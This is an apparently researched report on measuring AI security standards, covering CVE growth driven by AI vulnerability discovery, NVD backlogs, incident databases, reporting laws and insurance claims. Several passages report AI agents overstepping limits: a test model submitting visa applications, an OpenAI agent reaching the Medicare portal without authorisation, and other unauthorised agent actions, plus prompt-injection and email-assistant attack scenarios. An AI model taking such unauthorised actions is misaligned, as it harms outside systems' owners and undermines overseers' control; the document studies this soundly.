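The number of CVEs has grown faster than forecasters expected. FIRST had forecast 66,000 for 2026, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, and the actual number passed that in September. It had passed 100,000 by mid-November, compared with about 45,000 in all of 2025, a figure from NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). The NVD received nearly 17,500 in October, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to International Business Times Australia's *Patchpocalypse* (2026).

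AI tools explain much of this, though nobody knows how much. NDTV dates the surge from April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model could find and exploit flaws on its own. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, credited AI with helping to find 1,061 flaws in the first half of 2026. One of its managers told reporters that AI research is behind most of the increase, according to Clubic. Finders often don't say which tools they used, so 1,061 is probably far too low.

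The NVD had fallen behind before the surge. The contract for its analysts lapsed in February 2024, and the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that the backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. The office also examined 226 flaws that entered the KEV catalogue before NIST had analysed them. It considered one weekday a reasonable time to analyse each flaw, and NIST did not meet that target for 34 percent of them.

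On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every flaw in its vulnerability database. It now gives priority to flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software the federal government uses and in software that an earlier executive order defined as critical (eSecurity Planet, *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*, 2026). Other new flaws stay in the database as "lowest priority", and NIST moved the backlog from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that assigned the CVE had already supplied one.

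Because of these changes, a rise or fall in average severity between 2025 and 2026 may only reflect who did the scoring. Many AI tools will also have no official product list, because a small company's agent software may be neither critical nor in federal use. CISA produced such lists too, but stopped in December 2024. An evaluator could email NIST to ask it to enrich particular flaws in the panel's products.

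Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026) reports that NIST published a request for information on modernising the NVD in August, with 30 questions and a deadline of 13 October. Some of the questions concern the problems above. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reports that NIST asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are sufficient in an AI-driven environment.

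In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied for two non-profit groups and proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system rather than the NVD alone. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a blog post from disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, argued that vulnerability disclosure programmes should be part of the modernisation. That is sensible, since better enrichment can't help with flaws that never reach the database. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra welcomed AI for finding flaws but told Poireault that he would not yet trust it to repair critical systems.

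The government's other response is GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse mentioned earlier. According to Mondaq, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, and participation is voluntary. It collects reports of flaws that AI tools have found, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to the software's makers through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. It does not replace existing disclosure programmes or incident reporting. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The clearinghouse would also help evaluators if it published how many reports it received and how many turned out to be duplicates or false.

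False reports are a growing problem. CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026), which summarises a report by the security company Kaspersky, warns that some published flaws and attack code are AI-generated, that some of this material is wrong and that experts waste time checking it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bug bounty in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team. A fall in curl's recorded flaws next year would not be good evidence that curl has become safer.

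Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities in their products once they learn that attackers are exploiting them. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

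Reports under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act could become the best record of exploited flaws in AI products, but they will have gaps. The reporting duty covers products, so an AI service that runs entirely on its provider's servers may fall outside it. Makers can report only the attacks they find out about, and they are less likely to learn of one that arrives as an email to a customer's AI assistant. The reports are mostly confidential, and ENISA has until September 2028 to produce its first analysis of trends, so an evaluator who needs figures earlier will have to ask for totals. Any rise in known exploited flaws after September 2026 may be partly due to the new duty to report them.

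### Why counts can rise while security improves

The number of new records in a vulnerability database depends on how many products exist, how many flaws each has, what share of those flaws are found, and what share of the found flaws have a reporting channel. In the invented example below, each row adds one change to the row above, and flaws without a reporting channel never reach a database.

| Change | Products | Flaws in each | Share found | Share with a channel | New records |
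|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 50 | 10 | 10% | 60% | 30 |
| Researchers search harder | 50 | 10 | 25% | 60% | 75 |
| More vendors accept reports | 50 | 10 | 25% | 80% | 100 |
| More products go on sale | 60 | 10 | 25% | 80% | 120 |
| A standard removes a fifth of the flaws | 60 | 8 | 25% | 80% | 96 |

The number of records more than triples even though the average product has a fifth fewer flaws. The searching also helps, because if developers fix every recorded flaw, the number left in each product falls from 9.4 to 6.4.

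Vulnerability counts can change sharply from one year to the next. Google released 3,686 security fixes for the desktop version of Chrome between January and October 2026, compared with 270 in all of 2025. Chrome surely did not become 14 times more dangerous. Most of these flaws had probably been there for some time, and users who installed the updates are safer than before.

Following a standard can also directly raise a product's CVE count. ETSI's EN 304 223 asks organisations to publish a way to report vulnerabilities, so adopters' products may receive more CVEs than other products. Comparing the two groups by number of CVEs would then penalise adopters for complying.

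One solution is for the evaluator to keep the search effort constant by having the same team spend the same number of hours each year testing the same products with the same version of any AI tool. For public data, Epoch AI's online tool *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks down CVE counts since 2020 by reporting organisation, which helps show whether a rise came from a few very active reporters.

### Measures that work better

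The share of flaws that attackers exploit indicates danger better than the total number of flaws, but it depends heavily on who keeps the list. CISA's count of exploited flaws rose from 245 in 2025 to 283 by early November 2026. Because the total grew much faster, the exploited share fell from about 5 per 1,000 to about 3. VulnCheck's broader list has 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026, and its share has held steady at 14 per 1,000. Google's threat-intelligence group counted only 141 between January and August 2026, already more than its 127 for all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

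The share of flaws that were exploited fell or stayed the same, depending on the list, while the number of exploited flaws rose on both lists that give yearly figures. A falling share can mean only that AI tools are finding many obscure flaws that attackers would never have used. Evidence of exploitation often takes months to emerge, so the latest figures will probably rise. Counting the exploited flaws in a fixed set of products is a better way to judge a standard.

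Time to fix is closer to what a standard can influence. It is the time the developer takes to release a fix plus the time each organisation takes to install it. Averages mislead if they leave out unfixed flaws. If an organisation fixes five flaws in 10 days each and ignores five others for a year, its average time for completed fixes is 10 days. The share fixed within 30 days, which is 50 percent here, also counts the ignored flaws.

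The evaluator also has to consider how fast attackers move. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. If a standard cut the typical time to install a fix from 100 days to 90 over the same period, most adopters would go from finishing before the attacks began to finishing after, even though the standard made them faster. Some of the drop in VulnCheck's median may be an artefact, however. If VulnCheck groups flaws by publication date, those from 2026 have not yet had time to be exploited late, which makes their median shorter.

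For a weakness with no patch, such as prompt injection, the evaluator can record how long an organisation takes to bring the success rate of a planted attack below an agreed level. To be 95 percent confident that an attack succeeds less than 0.5 percent of the time, a tester has to see it fail about 600 times in a row.

The age of the systems in use shows how many fixes their owners have missed. NDTV reports that in September 2026 about 41 percent of Windows desktop web traffic in India came from Windows 10, which now gets security fixes only for users who enrol in an extended programme. Web traffic is a rough guide to the number of machines, but CVE counts don't show how many machines run old software. In the panel, the evaluator can instead record each AI product's version and the number of days since a newer version fixed a known flaw.

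The most useful measure for a study combines age with the KEV catalogue. It is the number of days each organisation ran a version with a known exploited flaw after a fix was available. If one firm fixed two such flaws in 5 and 10 days and another left one unfixed for 90 days, a count of flaws would make the first look twice as bad, even though it was exposed for 15 days and the second for 90. More searching would still add some days to every firm's total by revealing more exploited flaws, but the effect should be the same for adopters and non-adopters that use the same products.

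To calculate this, the evaluator needs each organisation's inventory, with the date of every upgrade, and a list of the versions affected by each flaw. The NVD should have that list for flaws in the KEV catalogue, since NIST still gives them priority. For exploited flaws that are only on other lists, such as VulnCheck's, the evaluator may have to compile the affected versions from the developers' announcements, which is manageable for a few dozen AI products. The result shows only how long each organisation ran a version with a known flaw, not whether anyone attacked it or what harm followed.

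## Use incident reports

Unlike the other sources, incident reports can provide evidence that an attack succeeded and describe the damage. Some reach databases through volunteers and software that collect them from the news, and others through companies that are legally required to send them to a government.

### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database (AIID), edited by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a news article or other account of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. An editor reviews it and decides whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025), which tested software that suggests matching incidents, describes this manual step as a bottleneck. The copy of the database used in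 that paper had 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, about 4.7 reports per incident, so a count of reports would largely measure press interest.

Reports on the same incident can also give different figures. In one AIID incident, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 24 workers went to hospital; according to the other, 54 received treatment. Both may be right if some workers were treated without going to hospital, but anyone extracting a number for harm has to choose between them.

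*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the database had more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, with 279 added that year. Some entries combine several events that a journalist covered in one story, so the number of harmful events is higher. A similar collection, AIAAIC, had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AIAAIC also includes controversies and classifies harm differently, so an evaluator can't simply add the two counts.

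The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software searches news articles, selects those about harm or possible harm from AI, and groups articles that seem to describe the same event. It can cover far more news than volunteers can, but each grouping mistake changes the count. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort AIID's incidents by type of risk and severity of harm. It collects no incidents of its own, so adding its total to AIID's would count the same incidents twice.

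Few of the incidents in these databases are attacks. Brennen (2026), of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, presented an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, in which 95 percent involved no attacker. That leaves eight or nine attacks in 33 years. The analysis predates the spread of chatbots and agents, so attacks may make up a larger share now. If the share were still 5 percent, AIID's 1,200 incidents would include about 60 attacks, as many as the 4,000 organisations in the invented example suffer in one year.

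Hoffmann found that most of the attacks recorded in AIID took place in experiments, so the usable number is smaller still. Researchers showed, for example, that an attacker could make a Tesla steer into oncoming traffic. AIID also includes real attacks, such as one in which somebody allegedly used fraudulent prompts to make a trading agent transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet. But such entries do not usually show whether the operator followed a security standard.

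Many of the remaining cases are jailbreaks, which users carry out to get a system to produce something harmful, such as a phishing email. Hoffmann treats attacks on AI systems and misuse as separate mechanisms but notes that attackers often attack a system in order to misuse it. A study of a security standard can reasonably count only jailbreaks that harmed the organisation running the system or its customers, and apply that rule from the start.

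Hoffmann also warns that AIID overrepresents incidents that attract press attention. If adopters of a standard tend to be large and well known, the press will cover more of their incidents, and the standard will look worse than it is.

### Reporting duties in law

Legal reporting duties should reveal incidents that journalists never hear about. Under the EU AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, must report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets time limits for the model developers' reports.

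In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) applies to operators in 16 sectors, including energy, finance and health care, whether or not AI is involved. The White House added its own demand in October 2026.

| Regime | Who reports | Time limit | To whom | Status in November 2026 |
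|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | Duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Developers | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 to 15 for other incidents | AI Office | Duty applies since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
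| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| CIRCIA | An estimated 316,000 operators | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Final rule under White House review |
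| White House demand | AI companies | Immediately | Government and affected parties | Announced October 2026, with no stated penalty |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the start date for New York.

These laws don't cover many incidents that matter to an evaluator. Suppose the email assistant described earlier reveals a customer's address and balance to a thief. California's law would not cover the leak. It covers catastrophic harm, theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that injures someone, and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. The EU Act can treat a breach of fundamental rights as a serious incident, but its reporting rules for high-risk systems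 usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary customer-service assistant.

CIRCIA comes closest to what an evaluator needs because the report comes from the victim, which is the organisation that may or may not have adopted a standard. However, only substantial incidents have to be reported. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists the tests, which include a substantial loss of confidentiality and significant disruption of operations. A leak of one record would probably not qualify, though a leak of 50,000 might. Most small businesses are exempt, but some organisations, such as certain hospitals and defence contractors, have to report whatever their size.

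The rule is also late. CISA missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and a later target of May 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). MeriTalk reports that CISA then missed a September target and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, where it was still pending on 11 November. National Law Review expects it to take effect early in 2027. The estimate of 316,000 operators, repeated in Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), comes from the 2024 proposal. The final number may be lower because CISA has been considering complaints that the proposal is too broad.

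Even when CIRCIA is in force, CISA's records won't contain every covered incident, because an operator can skip the report to CISA if it has already reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, two other duties will continue alongside CIRCIA. Cleared defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, and companies listed on a stock exchange must file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four days of deciding that an incident is important to investors. Evaluators who use only CISA's records will miss some incidents, but adding up all the agencies' totals will count some twice.

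Until the rule takes effect, most organisations can choose whether to report to CISA. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) describes the form CISA revised in November. An organisation can submit it without an account, and CISA estimates that gathering the information and completing the form takes 30 minutes. Even so, a firm that fears publicity or a lawsuit has little reason to report.

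The White House demand has the widest scope and the least detail. It came from the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Anthropic had just disclosed that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a public State Department form. The department processed none of them, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The force responded that reporting and repairing such incidents was a mandatory national security duty. It also said it would not tolerate late reports but named no penalties, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Companies may well comply, because the government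 both buys from them and regulates them. But without a definition of an incident, each company will decide what to report.

### Whether evaluators can see the reports

Outsiders mostly can't see reports made under these laws. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, but the state must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. CIRCIA also shields reports from public records requests and requires CISA to publish aggregated findings every quarter. The EU Act requires authorities to keep reports confidential. SEC filings are public, but they cover only listed companies and incidents large enough to matter to investors, and companies can leave out the technical details of an attack.

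Published summaries will give totals by period and perhaps by type of attack, but they are unlikely to give the separate totals for adopters and non-adopters that an evaluator needs. The evaluator could give the agency a list of certificate holders and a list of similar organisations without certificates, and ask how many reports came from each list. The agency would not have to reveal which organisations reported. Alternatively, the evaluator could ask every organisation in the panel for copies of the reports it files, under a confidentiality agreement signed before the baseline year.

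### The October 2026 practices

The guide that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October also covers reporting. It has ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* outlines the last three. Under the guide, developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with incident responders. They should meet any legal duty to report to CISA or the police, then voluntarily send information about AI-specific incidents to two new centres at NIST and NSA. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they should also share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

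The guide distinguishes an "SI control incident", in which the AI system is the source and acts beyond what anyone instructed, from an ordinary cyber incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movement of physical machinery, so a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses should be more common than incidents, so they could make a small study more informative, though two companies may disagree about what was foreseeable.

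One objection is that investigators often cannot tell at first whether an action was uninstructed. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* repeats this point from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. When an incident happens, an investigator has an account, its permissions and a list of actions, but usually does not know why the agent acted. BeyondTrust benefits from a focus on accounts, but the difficulty is real, as the email assistant example showed.

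Organisations that train and test advanced agents can sometimes provide the number of times an incident could have occurred, which public databases lack. Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. That rate covers only incidents the laboratory noticed in its own tests, so it can't be applied to companies that use agents in their work.

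People reading the same announcements count different numbers of disclosed incidents. A TechRadar contributor counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, but he counts more than 80 incidents. Part of that gap may exist because one account can describe several incidents.

### A common format for reports

Several groups want incident reports to use the same fields. The most advanced effort is ISO/IEC 25870, a draft international standard for describing AI incidents. The OECD requested it in 2025 and based it on its own list of 29 data elements. Garris's slides, *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, which the project's editor presented at NIST's May 2026 workshop, describe 36 elements in five categories: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, analysis of the incident, and other. The largest category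 describes the harm. The draft still had to pass through several stages, with a target date of 19 October 2027.

The ISO draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system that results, or can result, in harm. This includes near misses, so a blocked prompt injection could count as an incident, though not under a definition that requires a successful attack. If an organisation switched to the ISO definition during a study, its count could rise sharply without any change in attacks. Each record therefore needs a field for whether the attack succeeded.

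The draft doesn't specify who should report, to whom, or which events are reportable. Laws set those rules, and a common format alone would not make reports under different laws comparable. An evaluator starting a baseline now can't wait for the final version, but records that use the OECD's list of 29 elements should remain usable later, because Garris says the project aims to stay compatible with that list.

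### The fields an evaluation needs

An evaluator comparing adopters with non-adopters needs to know what the attacker did, whether it worked, when it happened, what it cost, which control failed and which standard the organisation followed. The table compares three sources of that information. The CIRCIA column lists what the act requires, because the final form is not yet public.

| Field | AIID | Draft ISO/IEC 25870 | CIRCIA |
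|---|---|---|---|
| Method of attack | If an article describes it | No specific field in the OECD list it builds on | Yes, including the vulnerability used |
| Date of the incident | Yes, sometimes approximate | Yes | Yes, as an estimated range |
| Loss | If an article gives it | Type and severity of harm | Effect on operations |
| Control that failed | Rarely | Possibly under "incident analysis" | The defences in place |
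| Standard adopted | No | Not among the five categories | No |

Of the three, CIRCIA provides the best information on controls because its reports must describe the security defences that were in place, where applicable. But a list of defences does not identify the one that failed. A report that lists access limits could describe an assistant whose limits worked while the attacker got in another way, or one whose limits an update had removed. The evaluator has to ask which control should have stopped the attack, whether it was running, and when the organisation last tested it.

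Loss figures are the least reliable part of an incident report. An organisation filing within 72 hours may not know how many customers were affected, let alone the cost, so its first figure should be treated as provisional. CIRCIA requires supplementary reports when new information emerges. Under the 2024 proposal, organisations would also have to keep related records for two years, long enough to answer most later questions about an incident. Insurance claims and surveys are better sources for the final cost.

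Incident report forms don't need to ask which standard applied if the evaluator can look it up. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Turri (2026) suggests linking incident reports to government registries that record each AI system's purpose, techniques and responsible parties. If a registry also recorded certificates and their dates, an evaluator could tell which standard covered a system on the day of an attack. The registry would also include systems with no incidents, which would help evaluators count the systems exposed to attack. For now, evaluators can use certificate lists instead if the incident report names the organisation.

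### Mandatory, voluntary and public reports together

Dixon and Frase argue that no single way of collecting reports is enough. They want mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports of incidents the mandatory rules don't cover, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. One authority would set the minimum fields for all three, and an independent board would investigate the most serious incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes.

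Their main evidence against relying on voluntary reports comes from hospitals. Between 1998 and 2003, New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state, 1.6 percent as many. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in reporting, because the Joint Commission asks for "sentinel events", those that cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and many adverse events are milder. But even if only a tenth of the New York events were that serious, the voluntary system would have received about one in six of them.

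Other reporting routes could help because rules can't anticipate every incident. A law that covers only model developers will miss a failure at a small firm using an unusual tool, while a customer may notice it immediately. A voluntary route may also reduce industry's resistance to a mandatory one. Turri adds that an anonymous channel, like those in aviation, would let engineers describe failures without fear of reprisal.

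However, more reports don't necessarily make better statistics. Between 2016 and 2021, US regulators investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. After a 2021 order made reporting mandatory, they recorded 522 crashes involving automated driving in under two years. Dixon and Frase attribute the increase largely to the order. An evaluator who didn't know about it might have concluded that a safety standard introduced in 2021 had made crashes more common.

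They also credit the New York data with helping hospitals reduce operations on the wrong patient or body part, which fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003 after new protocols in 2001. The protocols may have worked, but with counts this small, chance alone could easily produce a drop of eight, and there was no comparison group.

An evaluator looking for new kinds of attack should read reports from all three routes. For measuring a trend, it is better to use a single mandatory source whose rules stayed the same, and to keep the others separate. Otherwise, a rise in citizen reports after a television programme about AI would look like a rise in attacks.

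### Should security incidents have their own system?

Most AI incidents have no attacker, so some specialists want separate treatment for those that do. An OECD blog post, *When it comes to AI incidents*, argues that the OECD's common reporting fields omit what security teams need most, such as how an attacker caused the harm and how hard it would be to repeat. Security teams use these details to decide what to publish. A wide warning helps defenders if attackers already know about a weakness, but if few people know, publishing it before a fix is available may help attackers more. The post proposes either extra fields for security incidents or a parallel process for them. It also warns against requiring detailed attack reports for incidents that involve no attacker, such as injuries from a robot.

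*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering the same division as it updates its incident-response guidance, with Part A on cybersecurity incidents and possibly a Part B on misuse and malfunction.

People often have to report an incident before they know whether it was an attack or an accident. A customer who complains that an assistant sent her someone else's balance can't know whether an attacker caused it. If attacks and accidents go to separate databases, some attacks will stay in the wrong one. Separate databases also make it harder to compare the harm from each, even though a leaked balance harms the account holder equally in both cases.

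Some attacks also fit both categories. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack on AI, but they list training an uncensored model on another model's outputs as misuse. The campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning, mentioned earlier, could be either.

Extra fields on a common form are better than separate databases, at least for evaluation. The form should have a field for whether there was an attacker, with "unknown" as an option, and the organisation should be able to change its answer after an investigation. The evaluator can then count confirmed attacks and separately report the share of cases that remain unknown. If that share is large, or differs between adopters and non-adopters, the comparison between them is unreliable.

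### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar lists the portal among the outside systems that AI agents reached without authorisation during training or evaluation.

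Of the 84-day delay, 44 to 74 days passed before OpenAI knew of the incident, depending on which day in August it found out, and the remaining 10 to 40 passed before it told the government. The time limits in the laws described above start when a company learns of an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. A 72-hour limit would therefore have shortened only the second period, and Australia would still have waited 47 to 77 days.

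TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. If Services Australia had kept its logs for that long, the records from 18 June would have been due for deletion six days after OpenAI's notice. If OpenAI had then notified the agency a week later than it did, the agency might have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agent did.

Probably none of the laws in the table required OpenAI to tell Australia. The California and EU laws require reports to their own authorities, and neither CIRCIA nor New York's law was in force. The October practices, which are voluntary, advise developers to notify affected parties, but the agencies published them five weeks after the notice.

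The case is also hard to classify. For Services Australia it was unauthorised access to a computer system. In Raunak and Cihon's scheme it is an incident that AI caused, and in the October guide it would be a control incident if nobody had instructed the agent to enter the portal. An evaluator of EN 304 223 should leave it out of the main count because it was not an attack on an AI system, but someone who merges an ordinary breach database with an AI incident database could easily count it twice.

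Delays like this distort comparisons between years. If a new law led companies to search for incidents sooner, the following year's count would be more complete, so incidents would seem to have increased. Each record should have separate dates for the incident, its discovery, the notice to the victim and publication. Evaluators can then compare each year's count after the same waiting period.

### From an attack to a usable record

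Incidents are lost at several steps between an attack and a database, and adopters and non-adopters may lose different shares. Take a population ten times the size of the invented example, so that non-adopters suffer 400 harmful incidents in a year and adopters suffer 200. As before, non-adopters notice a quarter of theirs and adopters notice half. Suppose staff in both groups recognise 60 percent of the noticed incidents as attacks on an AI system. Non-adopters report a fifth of these, while adopters report two-fifths because following the standard has taught them where to report. Half of the reports have all the fields the evaluator needs.

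| Step | Non-adopters | Adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents | 400 | 200 |
| Noticed | 100 | 100 |
| Recognised as attacks on AI | 60 | 60 |
| Reported to the database | 12 | 24 |
| Usable for the study | 6 | 12 |

The database contains twice as many incidents from adopters as from non-adopters, although adopters really had half as many. Adopters reported 24 of their 200 incidents, or 12 percent, while non-adopters reported 12 of their 400, or 3 percent. Dividing each group's reports by its own reporting rate recovers the true totals. Dividing both by the average rate of 6 percent reverses them, giving 400 for adopters and 200 for non-adopters.

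There is evidence of loss at several of these steps. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks that CISA carried out on two critical infrastructure organisations at their request. At one, the testers took over several workstations and moved on to other systems, and the security team flagged none of it. At the other, the team caught the first intrusion and part of what followed. Two organisations are too few to estimate detection rates, but they show how much detection can vary among those willing to be tested.

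Reports can also fail to get through. In 2026 a researcher at the security firm GitGuardian found CISA's own cloud keys in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem on 15 May from a journalist's enquiry. CISA admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". An organisation reporting an attack on itself, rather than someone else's exposed keys, might have found the right form, but a small company with no security staff could easily give up after one unanswered email.

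An evaluator can measure the reporting rate, the share of incidents that reach a database, for each group in the panel. The planted attacks described earlier give the share of incidents that staff notice. Each organisation can then confidentially list the incidents it noticed, and the evaluator can search the databases for them. If adopters notice 50 percent of attacks and 24 percent of the noticed ones reach a database, their reporting rate is 12 percent. The estimate will be rough if there are few incidents, so the study should use the confidential lists as its main count and check them against the databases.

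## Measure losses with claims and surveys

Even a complete list of incidents doesn't show how much harm they caused. Suppose the 40 incidents among non-adopters in the invented example are 30 small leaks that cost $2,000 each and 10 thefts that cost $500,000 each, for a total of $5.06 million. A standard that prevented 20 of the small leaks would halve the number of incidents but reduce losses by less than 1 percent, while one that prevented five of the thefts would nearly halve the losses. An evaluator needs the cost of each incident to tell these standards apart.

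### What counts as a loss

The Atlantic Council sorts harm from cyber incidents into four categories:

- financial loss, such as ransoms, stolen funds, lost revenue and the cost of cleaning up
- physical harm, meaning deaths and injuries
- disruption, such as the time a hospital runs at reduced capacity
- compromised information, such as stolen customer records or trade secrets

One attack can cause several kinds of loss. If an AI email assistant leaks a customer's records and the firm shuts it down for a week, the evaluator should record the leak, the week of disruption and the cost of the investigation. Sales lost during that week should be counted as either financial loss or disruption, not both. Deaths and injuries should be counted separately, as they are in statistics on natural disasters.

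Compromised information is the hardest category to value. A thief takes a copy and leaves the original, so the victim may not notice. In the SolarWinds spying campaign, attackers sent malicious software updates in March 2020 and nobody discovered them until December. Even when a victim knows what the thief copied, most of the harm depends on what the thief does next.

The loss from stolen model weights is hard to value in dollars. The developer could use the model's training cost, say $100 million, but it still has the model and can keep selling access. It could instead estimate the sales it will lose to a rival with the copy, but that depends on whether the rival uses it and how soon a better model makes it obsolete. Neither figure includes the harm to other people if criminals use the model for attacks. It is better to record what the thief took, whether it was encrypted and any evidence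 of misuse, and to leave the dollar value blank until there is something to base it on. The evaluator can review the case each year.

A standard cost per record does not solve this. The 2026 edition of IBM's yearly study of breach costs puts customers' personal data at $192 per record, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026). But IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) warns against applying its per-record cost to breaches of millions of records, because the largest breach it studied involved about 113,000. The smallest involved nearly 3,000, so the figure is also a poor guide to the cost of the single record that the email assistant leaked.

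### Insurance claims

Insurers have good reason to check what an incident cost before they pay for it. They also know how many policies they have sold, so researchers can calculate how often policyholders make claims. Because insurers often ask applicants about their security controls, researchers can also use claims to test whether those controls work.

Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* divides an insurer's losses into frequency, the number of claims per policy, and severity, the average cost per claim. Multiplying the two gives the loss per policy. At the insurer Coalition, the frequency of claims for business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a work email account, rose 15 percent in 2025. The average loss fell 28 percent to $27,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. The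 loss per policy therefore fell by about 17 percent (1.15 × 0.72 ≈ 0.83), although someone counting only claims might conclude that losses had risen.

Severity can also change for reasons unrelated to security controls. Coalition's average claim cost fell 19 percent, according to its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). Coalition credits stronger security and faster responses, but some of the improvement may come from the recovery of $21.8 million in stolen funds, which limits losses without stopping any attacks. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the average claim from US businesses with revenue of at least $1 billion rose from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025, while claims from small and medium-sized firms stayed stable. Chubb attributes the rise partly to business interruption and privacy lawsuits. If mostly large firms adopt a standard, such a rise would make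 the standard look harmful.

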